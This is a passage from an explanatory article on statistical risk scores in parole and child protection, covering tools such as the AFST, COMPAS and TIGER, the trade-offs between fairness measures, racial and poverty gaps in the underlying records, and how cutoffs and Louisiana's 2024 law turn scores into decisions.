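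An invented example shows how this is possible. Ten prisoners have estimated chances of arrest of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%. The board releases the three at 10, 20 and 30%, an average of 20%. It could have released the six safest prisoners with the same average. It released fewer because it refused the prisoners at 5 and 15%, whose low risk would have offset that of the prisoner at 40%.

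In this example, releasing six men instead of three raises the expected number of arrests from 0.6 to 1.2, although the arrest rate stays the same. A policy can therefore lead to more crime even "without raising the arrest rate". Some of the additional arrests might have happened anyway a few years later, when the men's sentences ran out, and the public might well accept the increase in exchange for keeping fewer people in prison.

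The result also depends on the estimates for the men whom the board refused. The board may have refused the man at 5% because he threatened someone at his hearing, which the data don't show. If the three additional men were twice as risky as the model estimated, the arrest rate among the six would be 30%. But the board could then leave out the riskiest of them and release five men at the original rate of 20%, still two more than it did. A finding as large as the one for New York can hold despite a fair amount of such error, though the gain would be smaller.

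Laqueur and Copus checked their estimates by testing the model on people whom the board had refused parole and who later left prison when their sentences expired. If the predictions are accurate for this group, the board was probably not detecting dangers that the model missed. The test is good but incomplete, because these prisoners were older and had spent longer in prison by the time they left, so some may have been less dangerous then than at their hearings. The test also excludes prisoners whose sentences have no end date, unless the board eventually releases them.

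The comparison also treats risk as the only reason to refuse parole, but a board might lawfully refuse a man with a 5% chance of arrest because he killed someone. Part of the gap between the board's decisions and the model's ranking therefore comes from the board's other aims, and only the rest comes from bad forecasting.

### Equally good models, different answers

Even when the outcomes are known, a person's label can depend on which model the developers happened to choose. Researchers call this model multiplicity. If nobody has a good reason to prefer one model over another, a label that depends on the choice is arbitrary. Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens with Catalan prisoners. They collected 78 simple scoring formulas that performed within 1% of the best one they had found and made similar errors across groups.

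The 78 formulas weight the same facts quite differently, but two formulas picked at random gave a randomly chosen prisoner the same label 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same label to nearly 70% of the 1,881 people in the test. For the rest, more than 560 people, the label depended on which formula was used. Most of them had scores close to the cutoff.

The formulas could have disagreed far more. If a large number of formulas each misclassify a share L of people, the average agreement between two of them can be as low as about

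1 − 2L(1 − L)

This minimum occurs when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. If L is 35%, roughly the error rate of the single formulas that Singh and Castillo tested, the minimum is about 55%. The real figure was 91% because the formulas were mostly wrong about the same people, so if one formula was wrong about a prisoner, most of the alternatives would have been wrong about him too.

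The 91% may not apply to other tools. Earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their formulas were more alike because they had to meet additional requirements, such as never penalising progress. A good formula outside the 78 might also give a different label to someone whom all 78 label the same way.

They propose giving each prisoner the lowest of his 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. The next table compares this rule with RisCanvi and with rating everyone low-risk.

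| Rule | Correct labels | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone low-risk | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 68.9% | 27.8% |

The three rules make different errors, but an official who saw only the first column would think them equally good. RisCanvi flags few people and misses five out of six reoffenders. The lowest-score rule finds most of the reoffenders but flags more than a quarter of the people who would have stayed out of prison, even though it resolves doubt in each person's favour.

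### How much of the future is in the file

Better models may not help much if the records lack the information needed for a good prediction. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020), tested this on a large scale. In it, 160 research teams used detailed data on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

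The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple four-variable model. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, which resembles the pattern among the Catalan formulas. Some families' lives changed in ways that no team predicted.

This result is a good reason to doubt that an agency can fix a weak model by adding a few hundred more variables. It does not prove that removal or reoffending is equally hard to predict. The data on the families came from surveys, whereas the AFST uses years of official records to predict what officials will do next, which is probably easier.

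In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found something similar for reoffending. They recruited people online, showed them short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right about 67% of the time. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

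*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin et al., 2020) repeated the experiment and found nearly the same result under the original conditions. But those conditions had helped the participants by telling them after each answer whether they were right. Parole officials get no such feedback, and without it the participants fell further behind the algorithms. The algorithms also did better than the participants on three other datasets, and when both had more risk factors to work from.

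The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People who get feedback can learn how common reoffending is and adjust their guesses, while a fitted formula already includes that information. Lin and co-authors give good reason to prefer a formula to an untrained person's unaided guess, but they do not show that the formula is accurate about individuals. Neither study tested parole board members who had read a full file and interviewed the prisoner.

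### What a group rate means for one person

Many critics of risk scores argue that a rate for a group gives no information about an individual. A prisoner who learns that 30% of people with his score reoffend, for example, may answer that the figure describes other men and that he will either commit another crime or not.

Group rates give some information about individuals. Suppose an agency has two reports and one free investigator. If the tool gives one family a 48% chance of removal and the other 0.5%, the agency has a reason to send the investigator to the first. Anyone who forecasts what a stranger will do also relies on what they know about other people. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous has learned from earlier prisoners which signs suggest danger, even if she has never worked out their reoffending rate.

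But everyone belongs to many groups, and those groups reoffend at different rates. Daniel, the invented robber from the previous section, is one of the prisoners with six points on the Salient Factor Score, but also one of the men who have stopped drinking and one of the robbers who have finished a diploma. One tool could give him a 20% risk and another 50%, and both could be perfectly calibrated, because each groups him with different people. So there is no single correct number for Daniel, and "your risk is 20%" means "20% of the people who match you on these facts reoffended".

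A death in the Japanese prefecture of Mie shows why it matters who is in the group and what the rate counts. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a four-year-old girl had died after officials decided, on the basis of an AI assessment, not to take her into custody. Much of the coverage focused on the system's figure for her, 39%. Kishimoto and Kudo found that the staff had made their decision in February 2022, before anyone used the system, and that the figure came out the next day. (Mie's system is separate from the national tool.)

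The 39% meant that officials had taken custody of the child in 39% of past cases with similar assessment sheets. It did not measure her chance of being hurt. When she died in May 2023, nobody had updated the figure in more than a year, because the office had been unable to meet her and her mother. By then staff knew something important about her that the figure did not take into account.

The objection is therefore strongest when an official knows something about a person that is missing from the score and would clearly change the odds. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. We should ignore the formula if he has just broken his leg. People can abuse this argument by claiming an exception in every case, so the fact should have an obvious effect on the outcome. Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind man in a wheelchair whom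 TIGER rated a moderate risk, is an example. Few of the people the developers based the score on can have been in his condition, and a parole board could see it as soon as he came into the room.

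## Unequal errors by race, poverty and disability

A tool can seem accurate overall while making far more mistakes about one group than another. These gaps usually begin in the records used to build the tool.

### Who has a record

In Allegheny County, 13.5% of residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to the child protection agency involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. The AFST counts earlier reports, so a family whose neighbours and teachers call readily will tend to score higher than an equally troubled family that nobody calls about.

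Some of the racial gap in reports comes from the people who make them. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse in Black children and to overlook it in white children. Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in danger, because poverty makes maltreatment more likely. In several studies, racial gaps in reports and foster care placements shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for income. But income does not seem to explain everything. Baron and co-authors found that in Michigan a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to lead to foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. They attributed at most 19% of this difference to the staff who screen calls. A model trained to predict removal would reproduce the whole difference, including the part that arose elsewhere in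 the process.

Criminal records have a similar weakness, because some of the people whom researchers count as not reoffending were never caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 30% of people released from prison commit another crime, but police catch 60% of them in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second. The recorded reoffending rates would be 18% and 12%. A model fitted to these records would rate people from the first neighbourhood as 50% more likely to reoffend, and its predictions would match the recorded outcomes. A bias test that used the same records would not detect this error. Predicting convictions instead of arrests would exclude some arrests of innocent people, but it would still miss the crimes that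 police never solved.

### Poverty and disability as inputs

In the invented family used earlier to explain the AFST, a baby's score of 18 made investigation the default. Her total included 0.3 because her mother had used a public mental health service and another 0.3 because Medicaid had paid for the birth. If the mother had seen a private therapist and had private insurance, and everything in the home were the same, the baby's total would fall from −0.8 to −1.4 and her estimated chance of removal from 31% to 20%, well below the level at which investigation becomes the default.

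Such weights may improve the predictions, as the county could argue, since a mother on Medicaid has less money to repair a broken heater. But the better-off family's lower score also reflects how little the county knows about it. The tool may therefore miss danger in families that can pay for privacy, and an agency that relies on the tool would keep looking mainly at the poor.

Developers have made different choices about these records. Unlike the AFST's second version, a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, uses data on eligibility for public welfare but leaves out parents' criminal records, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

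Mental health and addiction records raise a further problem, because many of the people who have them are disabled. A record of treatment is an ambiguous sign. A father who gets help for his depression may be a safer parent than one who refuses to see a doctor, but only the first has a record. Parents who learn that treatment can raise their score also have a reason to avoid it. And if caseworkers have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents in the past, a model trained on removals will treat the disability as a sign of danger. (The US Justice Department has looked into whether the AFST discriminates against disabled people.)

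### Why leaving out race does not remove it

Neither the AFST nor New York City's model of severe harm uses race as an input, but other inputs can still carry much of the same information. In *Calculated Risks*, a study of the New York model, Washington (2026) names zip code, service use and case history as such inputs.

In a hypothetical county with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white families, 400 of the Black families and 200 of the white ones have earlier reports. A model that does not use race gives every family with an earlier report a 20% risk and every other family 5%. If the agency investigates everyone above 15%, it will investigate 40% of the Black families and 20% of the white ones. Removing earlier reports from the model as well might not help, because a method such as LASSO would then put more weight on other variables correlated with them, such as neighbourhood or a parent's time in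 jail.

Leaving race out of a model can even prevent it from correcting for biased reporting. Suppose 400 Black families and 200 white families have an earlier report, but people report Black families on weaker evidence, so serious harm follows in 15% of the Black families and 30% of the white ones. That is 60 families in each group, or 120 of the 600, so a model without race gives them all a 20% risk, which is too high for the Black families and too low for the white ones. A model that included race could give each group the right figure, but a US agency would then have to defend treating families differently because of their race, which the law rarely allows. The agency would also need reliable records of harm, and a record of removals might contain the same bias as the reports.

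A tool may also work less well for a group that was small or absent in the data used to build it. This was the concern about Indigenous prisoners in *Ewert v. Canada*.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk, and those who did reoffend were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. Another group of ProPublica's critics found that the scores were calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

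Northpointe and ProPublica both had their numbers right. Chouldechova showed that an imperfect tool cannot meet both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's when two groups have different base rates.

The proof needs only some counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of these reoffenders whom the tool misses, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN people. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones, which means that the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend:

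FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The table applies this to two invented groups. The tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| Reoffend | 600 | 420 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 390 | 273 |
| Others flagged | 260 | 182 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 780 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 23% |

A flag is right 60% of the time in either group, but a member of Group A who will never reoffend is almost twice as likely to be flagged. No adjustment to the formula can make all three rates equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

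In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher cutoff for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, the number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

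Given the identity, unequal false positive rates do not prove that the tool was badly built. But the identity doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair, because the base rates measure recorded reoffending. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders, policing accounts for some of the 12-point difference and some of the apparent agreement on PPV.

### What the choice of measure commits an agency to

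If a parole board requires equal positive predictive value (PPV) across races, prisoners labeled "high risk" are equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. But the board must then accept that prisoners who would not reoffend are more likely to be denied parole if they belong to the group with the higher reoffending rate.

A board that insists on equal false positive rates must either let the tool miss more reoffenders in one group or let PPV differ between groups. Chouldechova calculates that if PPV stayed equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white rate. The board could let PPV differ by, for example, setting a higher cutoff for Black prisoners than for white ones. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases. But a white prisoner could then be refused parole with the same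 score as a Black prisoner who was released, and many people would regard that as plain discrimination.

The right measure also depends on what happens to the people flagged. False positives matter most when a flag keeps someone in prison or leads to an investigation. When a flag leads to an offer of help, as in Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme, false negatives may matter more, because families who needed help are not offered it. An agency therefore needs to decide what the score is for before it decides which errors to equalise.

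### Two comparisons in Allegheny County

Whether the AFST makes racial gaps worse depends on what it is compared with. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the staff's decisions with those that would have followed from the score alone. The comparison covers reports from August 2016 to mid-2018 that staff were free to dismiss, and the score-only scenario assumes that the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

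The county later sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis*. Relying on the score alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The staff, who could see the score, chose to investigate 50.2% and 43.1%, respectively, a gap of 7.1 points.

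Most of the staff were not trying to reduce the gap, according to a 2022 blog post of the same title by GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota. They used old records to work out what was happening in the family now, instead of counting each record against the parents. One worker looked at criminal and medical files only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term from ten years ago was irrelevant now.

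The score-only policy never existed, and the county says it never lets the tool decide by itself. The policy would also have investigated more children overall than the staff did, and it used the first version of the AFST, which included a since-abandoned model of repeat reports. The result is a good argument against automating the decision with that version, but it does not show whether the staff would have done better or worse without a score.

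In the same project, correcting the data reversed one of these comparisons. The score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was designed to predict in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the AFST, using reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

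To study removals, they also used a comparison group, the abuse reports that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate. The AFST could not affect whether these were investigated, so a change in the racial gap that appeared in both groups probably had another cause. After allowing for such changes, they estimate that the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%, from about 3.5. The estimate is imprecise. If the tool had made no difference, chance would produce a result this large slightly more than one time in 20.

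Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives a larger reduction of 73%, from 4.3% to 1.2%. That figure predates the final article and covers only reports that the county investigated. The 48% figure is the better guide because it covers all the reports that staff could have dismissed, and the AFST itself changed which reports led to an investigation.

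| | Stapleton and colleagues | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Score alone against staff with the score | Staff before the tool against staff with it |
| Unit | Children | Reports |
| Gap in investigations | 17.9 points against 7.1 | 10.9 points, then 3.3 lower |
| Gap in removals | Not the main question | About 3.5 points, then 1.7 lower |
| Built the AFST? | No | Two of the three authors |

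The findings are compatible, because staff using the score can make fairer decisions than the score would make alone and fairer decisions than staff made before they had it. But Stapleton and colleagues also report that the gap was 7.8 points before the AFST was introduced and barely changed afterward. Their data cover fewer years and count children instead of reports, which may explain the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap in investigations fell sharply at first and then partly returned. The reduction lasted among the highest-scoring reports, where investigation is the default.

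The gap can shrink because fewer Black families lose their children or because the agency investigates more white families. There are signs of the second. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that staff dismissed but where a child went into care within six months. These fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, which suggests that the tool directed staff to high-risk white families they would have overlooked. They regard this as an improvement for both groups, but that judgement assumes that the removals were justified, and it tests the tool against the same outcome it predicts.

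Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, two of the article's three authors, built the AFST under contract to the county. The article discloses this, along with their continuing work for the county and their interests in a data consultancy. These ties are a reason to want a replication by outsiders, but the design is sound and the published tables show the weak points. In their Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills also found a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-risk children when staff could see a score.

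### Withdrawing a tool

Some agencies have dropped predictive tools without waiting for such evidence. Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using its algorithm in 2022 after critics raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, according to news reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. California's Department of Social Services gave up plans for a predictive tool partly for similar reasons.

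Oregon may have been right to stop using its tool, since an agency should not have to prove that a tool is harmful before dropping it. But the decision is not evidence that the tool had widened the gap, and dropping a tool does not close a gap that existed before it. Allegheny County's 10.9-point gap arose when staff were working without a score.

Some critics object to more than the size of the gap. Washington read more than 1,200 pages of documents about the New York model and interviewed 12 Black parents three times each. The parents could not see their ratings, but they said they felt the effects in the services the agency required and in how caseworkers treated them. Some said that contact with the agency had made domestic violence more dangerous for them. Critics who take this view see the tool as extending the regulation of Black families, which equal error rates would not make acceptable.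 Even a correct flag can do harm if the agency's response makes matters worse.

Twelve interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, or whether white parents with similar scores have them too. But they reveal consequences that a table of errors leaves out. Several parents said being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing, though a family might be glad of the flat and still resent having to come under suspicion to get it.

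### When only a few can be chosen

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, published in August, argue that a more accurate score can increase inequality between groups when an agency can act on only a few cases. In their model, each person has a true level of risk Z, and the average in one group is higher than in the other by an amount Δ. The agency sees only a score Y:

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

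Here ε is random noise, and ρ runs from 0, where the score is all noise, to 1, where it equals the true risk. The agency selects everyone with a score above a cutoff t, which rises as places become scarcer. Moon and colleagues measure inequality by D, a person's chance of selection in the higher-risk group divided by the chance in the other. When t is high, D grows roughly in proportion to

exp(t × ρ × Δ)

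Accuracy matters more when places are scarce because the three quantities multiply. The table uses the group averages from their simulation, where Δ is 0.5. Each cell gives the share selected in the higher-risk group, the share selected in the other group, and the ratio between them.

| | Agency selects half | Agency selects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak score (ρ = 0.2) | 52%, 48%, ratio 1.1 | 5.5%, 4.5%, ratio 1.2 |
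| Perfect score (ρ = 1) | 60%, 40%, ratio 1.5 | 7.4%, 2.6%, ratio 2.9 |

With a perfect score, the ratio nearly doubles as places become scarce, but the difference in percentage points falls from 20 to about 5. Moon and colleagues prefer the ratio, because when an agency selects hardly anyone, differences in points are always small. Both figures are worth reporting. The AFST's first version shows the same pattern. Black children were 1.36 times as likely as white children to score 15 or more, but 1.56 times as likely to meet the stricter test for a mandatory investigation, while the gap fell from 17.9 points to 11.7. (The stricter test used only the removal model, so the cutoff was not the only difference.)

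Moon and colleagues also tested the idea on 583 families served by the Children's Aid Society of Toronto. A language model labelled 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals, and each family's risk score was the share of its notes that did not. The average score was 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for those served by outer-city teams. If the agency gave priority to the 5% of families with the highest scores, it would select 9.1% of the inner-city families and 3.2% of the outer-city families. Adding random noise to the scores narrowed the gap.

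These data compare parts of a city, not races, and the top 5% is only about 29 families. The agency had not used the scores to ration anything. The result also does not show that the selection would be unfair. If inner-city families are further from their goals, a good score ought to pick more of them, and a noisier one would spread places more evenly by passing over some families in greater need. Selection would burden the inner-city families if it meant a visit from an investigator, but if it meant extra help, the outer-city families would miss out.

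Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could group all high-scoring cases together and choose among them by lottery. This makes most sense when the scores in the group differ by less than their likely error, because the ranking then means little. If the scores differ by more, the lottery would pass over some children in favor of others who are in less danger.

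## From a score to a decision: cutoffs, defaults and automatic bars

Someone has to decide how high a score must be, even when a lottery then chooses among the high-scoring families. A model may estimate that a child has a 20% chance of being removed from home, but past records can't settle whether 20% justifies an investigation. That depends on how bad it would be to investigate a family unnecessarily or to miss a child in danger.

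### What a cutoff assumes

Suppose an agency must either intervene in a case or leave it alone, and that the harm will happen with probability p if it does nothing. Let L_FP be the loss from a needless intervention (a false positive) and L_FN the loss from a missed case (a false negative). If the agency intervenes, the intervention is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_FP. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × L_FN. Intervening is better when

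p × L_FN > (1 − p) × L_FP

Adding p × L_FP to both sides and dividing by L_FP + L_FN gives the cutoff:

p > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN)

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error. If a missed case counts four times as heavily as a needless intervention, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

| Judgement about the two mistakes | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| A missed case is 19 times as bad | 5% |
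| A missed case is 4 times as bad | 20% |
| They are equally bad | 50% |
| A needless intervention is 4 times as bad | 80% |

A cutoff of 5% might suit an offer of parenting classes, which a family can decline. Someone who accepts a 20% cutoff for investigations does not have to accept it for removals. If a needless removal is six times as bad as a needless investigation, and a missed case is still four times as bad as a needless investigation, the cutoff for removal is 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%.

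In parole, the loss depends on how long a refusal lasts. Suppose a board weighs a new crime four times as heavily as a needless year in prison. If it can hear a refused prisoner again after a year, its cutoff is 20%. If state law makes him wait five years, a needless refusal costs five years instead of one, and the cutoff rises to 5 / (5 + 4), about 56%. (The longer wait may also prevent more crime, so p has to be the chance of a crime during the years he would otherwise have been free.)

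A parole board that uses a cutoff has weighed a year of a prisoner's life against an assault on a stranger, even though some people would refuse to make that comparison. Using a cutoff at probability p means treating a missed case as (1 − p) / p times as bad as a needless intervention. In the Colorado hotline tool, a score of 15 means a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 means 48%. A county that investigated every family scoring 15 or more would be treating a missed removal as about six times as bad as a needless investigation. If it investigated only the families scoring 20, it would be treating the two as about equally bad.

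The formula assumes that the intervention always prevents the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the cutoff becomes L_FP / (L_FP + e × L_FN). With the four-to-one weights, the cutoff is 33% for an intervention that works half the time and 50% for one that works a quarter of the time. If the intervention never works, no score is high enough to justify it. An official who believes the Michigan research on removal should therefore set a lower cutoff for removing a child than one who believes the Swedish research, even if they agree about the child's risk and how bad each mistake is.

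### Allegheny County's defaults

Allegheny County uses its cutoffs to set defaults. The first version of the AFST attached a "mandatory screen-in" to scores of 18 or more, but the rule did not oblige anyone to investigate, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff followed it for 61% of the flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. The county's 2024 review cites research in which supervisors overrode only about a quarter of these defaults. The figures probably differ because they cover different months or define an override differently.

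A screener could see a very high score for a family that did not trigger this rule, because the displayed score could come from the model of repeat reports, while the rule used only the removal model. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of a referral with two children. The older scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, the younger scored 7 and 11, and the screener saw 15.

The second version had defaults at both ends of the scale. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services sets out the rules as they stood in April 2024:

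| Family's score | Children in the home | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 18–20 | All 16 or older | The number | None |
| 13–17 | Any age | The number | None |
| 1–12 | At least one under 7 | The number | None |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Dismiss |

The age limits are value judgements too. A missed case is arguably worse when the child is a baby, who cannot run to a neighbour or tell a teacher, and a larger L_FN means a lower cutoff. The county therefore does not make dismissal the default for a low score if a child under seven lives in the home. The limits also produce abrupt changes. A family with a score of 12 whose youngest child is six has no default, but dismissal becomes the default at the same score once that child turns seven.

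Intake supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do. But under the high-risk protocol, the screener sees only the label and cannot tell whether the score is 18 or 20, although the chance of removal rises steeply at the top of the scale.

The defaults seem to change decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that after the county introduced the second version of the tool, investigations became much more likely for children under the high-risk protocol. The average score of investigated children also rose. Yet the chance that an investigation led the county to accept the family for services fell by eight percentage points. The default may have sent investigators to more families who did not need them. But acceptances also fell for abuse reports that the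 county must investigate whatever the score, so other policy changes probably explain some of the drop.

### How a low score became a condition of parole

Louisiana's parole law once gave the risk score a modest role. The version in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020) normally required a unanimous vote of a three-member panel to grant parole. Two votes were enough if the prisoner had a low-risk rating, had completed certain programmes, had no conviction for a sex offence and had committed no major disciplinary offence in the past 12 months. A prisoner with a moderate or high rating could still get parole, but only by a unanimous vote.

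In 2024 the Louisiana Legislature turned most of that list into conditions for any parole. Its *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) requires the panel to be unanimous and allows parole "only if" the prisoner has a low-risk rating, has completed the programmes and has gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence. The law took effect on 1 August 2024. The current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, contains no procedure for overriding the rating. It still directs the board to consider a prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison, but a prisoner with a moderate rating gets no hearing at which the board could do so.

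The statute requires a low-risk designation from a "validated" instrument that the head of the corrections department has approved. It does not mention TIGER or give a probability. The boundary between low and moderate risk therefore determines who can get a hearing, and the department could apparently move it without a vote in the legislature. Since the state has not published the probability at that boundary, outsiders cannot work out how much weight the state gives to a needless year in prison.

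A separate law, which the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) summarises, ended parole for most people whose crimes took place on or after 1 August 2024. The score matters mainly for people already in prison by then. About 13,000 of them, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, according to ProPublica, though some were not eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses scores to rule out so many prisoners automatically. (Legal scholars also question whether the state can apply the rule to people it had already sentenced.)

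Calvin Alexander was one of them. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, with a clean disciplinary record and a hearing set for September 2024. His daughter had prepared a room for him in New Orleans. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote that he no longer qualified because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He has about five years left to serve, and his family fears he will not live that long.

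Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. His warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and driving a truck, and he had not violated his parole.

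Allen's success does not show that the rating was wrong, since a person at moderate risk can still stay out of trouble, and the state has not published how other prisoners with his rating have done. His hearing gave the board information that the score left out. Suppose 100 prisoners have an average risk of 30% and the board's cutoff is 20%. An automatic bar would keep all 100 in prison. If hearings let the board distinguish 40 men whose risk is 15% from 60 whose risk is 40%, it can release the 40 without changing its cutoff. This advantage disappears if the board mostly favors prisoners who speak well.

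### How much of the fall the score explains

Parole has become rare in Louisiana since Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* compares his first two years with the two before:

| | Two years before | First two years under Landry | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 | −60% |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 | −78% |
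| Paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 | −46% |

If the board had kept granting parole at the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. On this calculation, fewer hearings account for 515 of the 673 lost paroles and the lower grant rate for the other 158. If the board had instead held the old 1,785 hearings at the new rate, there would have been about 463 releases. The lower rate then accounts for 395 of the lost paroles and fewer hearings for the other 278. Both changes reduced the number of paroles, but we can't tell from these figures which mattered more.

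The score can explain only part of the fall in hearings. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month. Hearings fell from an average of 74 a month to 30, so cancellations on that scale would account for roughly a third of the drop. The share could be larger, because the count of 70 leaves out prisoners the rule barred before the board had set a hearing date.

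Other rules kept people from the board. Some prisoners no longer qualify because of a disciplinary offence two or three years ago. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) describes longer waits after a refusal, generally five years for a violent or sexual crime and three for many first violent offences. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says another reason is that once the board had dealt with the additional people made eligible by reforms in 2017, the remaining prisoners were more often serving time for violent or sexual crimes.

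The timing also suggests that parole releases were falling before the score became a bar. ProPublica reported an average of 32 releases a month in 2023 and six a month once the law was in force. If six a month continued through 2025, about 100 of the 185 releases happened in the 17 months under the law. The other 85 or so would have happened in Landry's first seven months, at about 12 a month, well under half the 2023 rate.

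The lower grant rate is even harder to attribute to the score, because barring everyone rated moderate or high should leave applicants who look safer and so raise the rate. But many of the people who still get hearings now need all three votes for parole, when two used to be enough. If each member independently had a 60% chance of voting yes, at least two would vote yes in 65% of cases, and all three in 22%. The true effect is smaller, because members see the same file and tend to agree.

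Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Two of his appointees voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the chair, whom his predecessor appointed, did so nearly twice as often. A panel that must be unanimous cannot grant parole more often than its strictest member votes for it. The board assigns members at random, so about 71% of three-member panels would include at least one of these two appointees.

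Ray Soileau's case shows these other obstacles. In August 2025 he asked for release near the end of a 14-year sentence for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who has one leg and poor health, begged the board to send him home, and the local assistant police chief supported her. Four of the five members voted yes, including two Landry appointees. But the vote had to be unanimous, and the fifth member voted no, so Soileau must wait five years to apply again. His score had not kept him from getting a hearing. The old law would also have required a unanimous vote, because he had attacked a police officer, but he could have applied again after two years.

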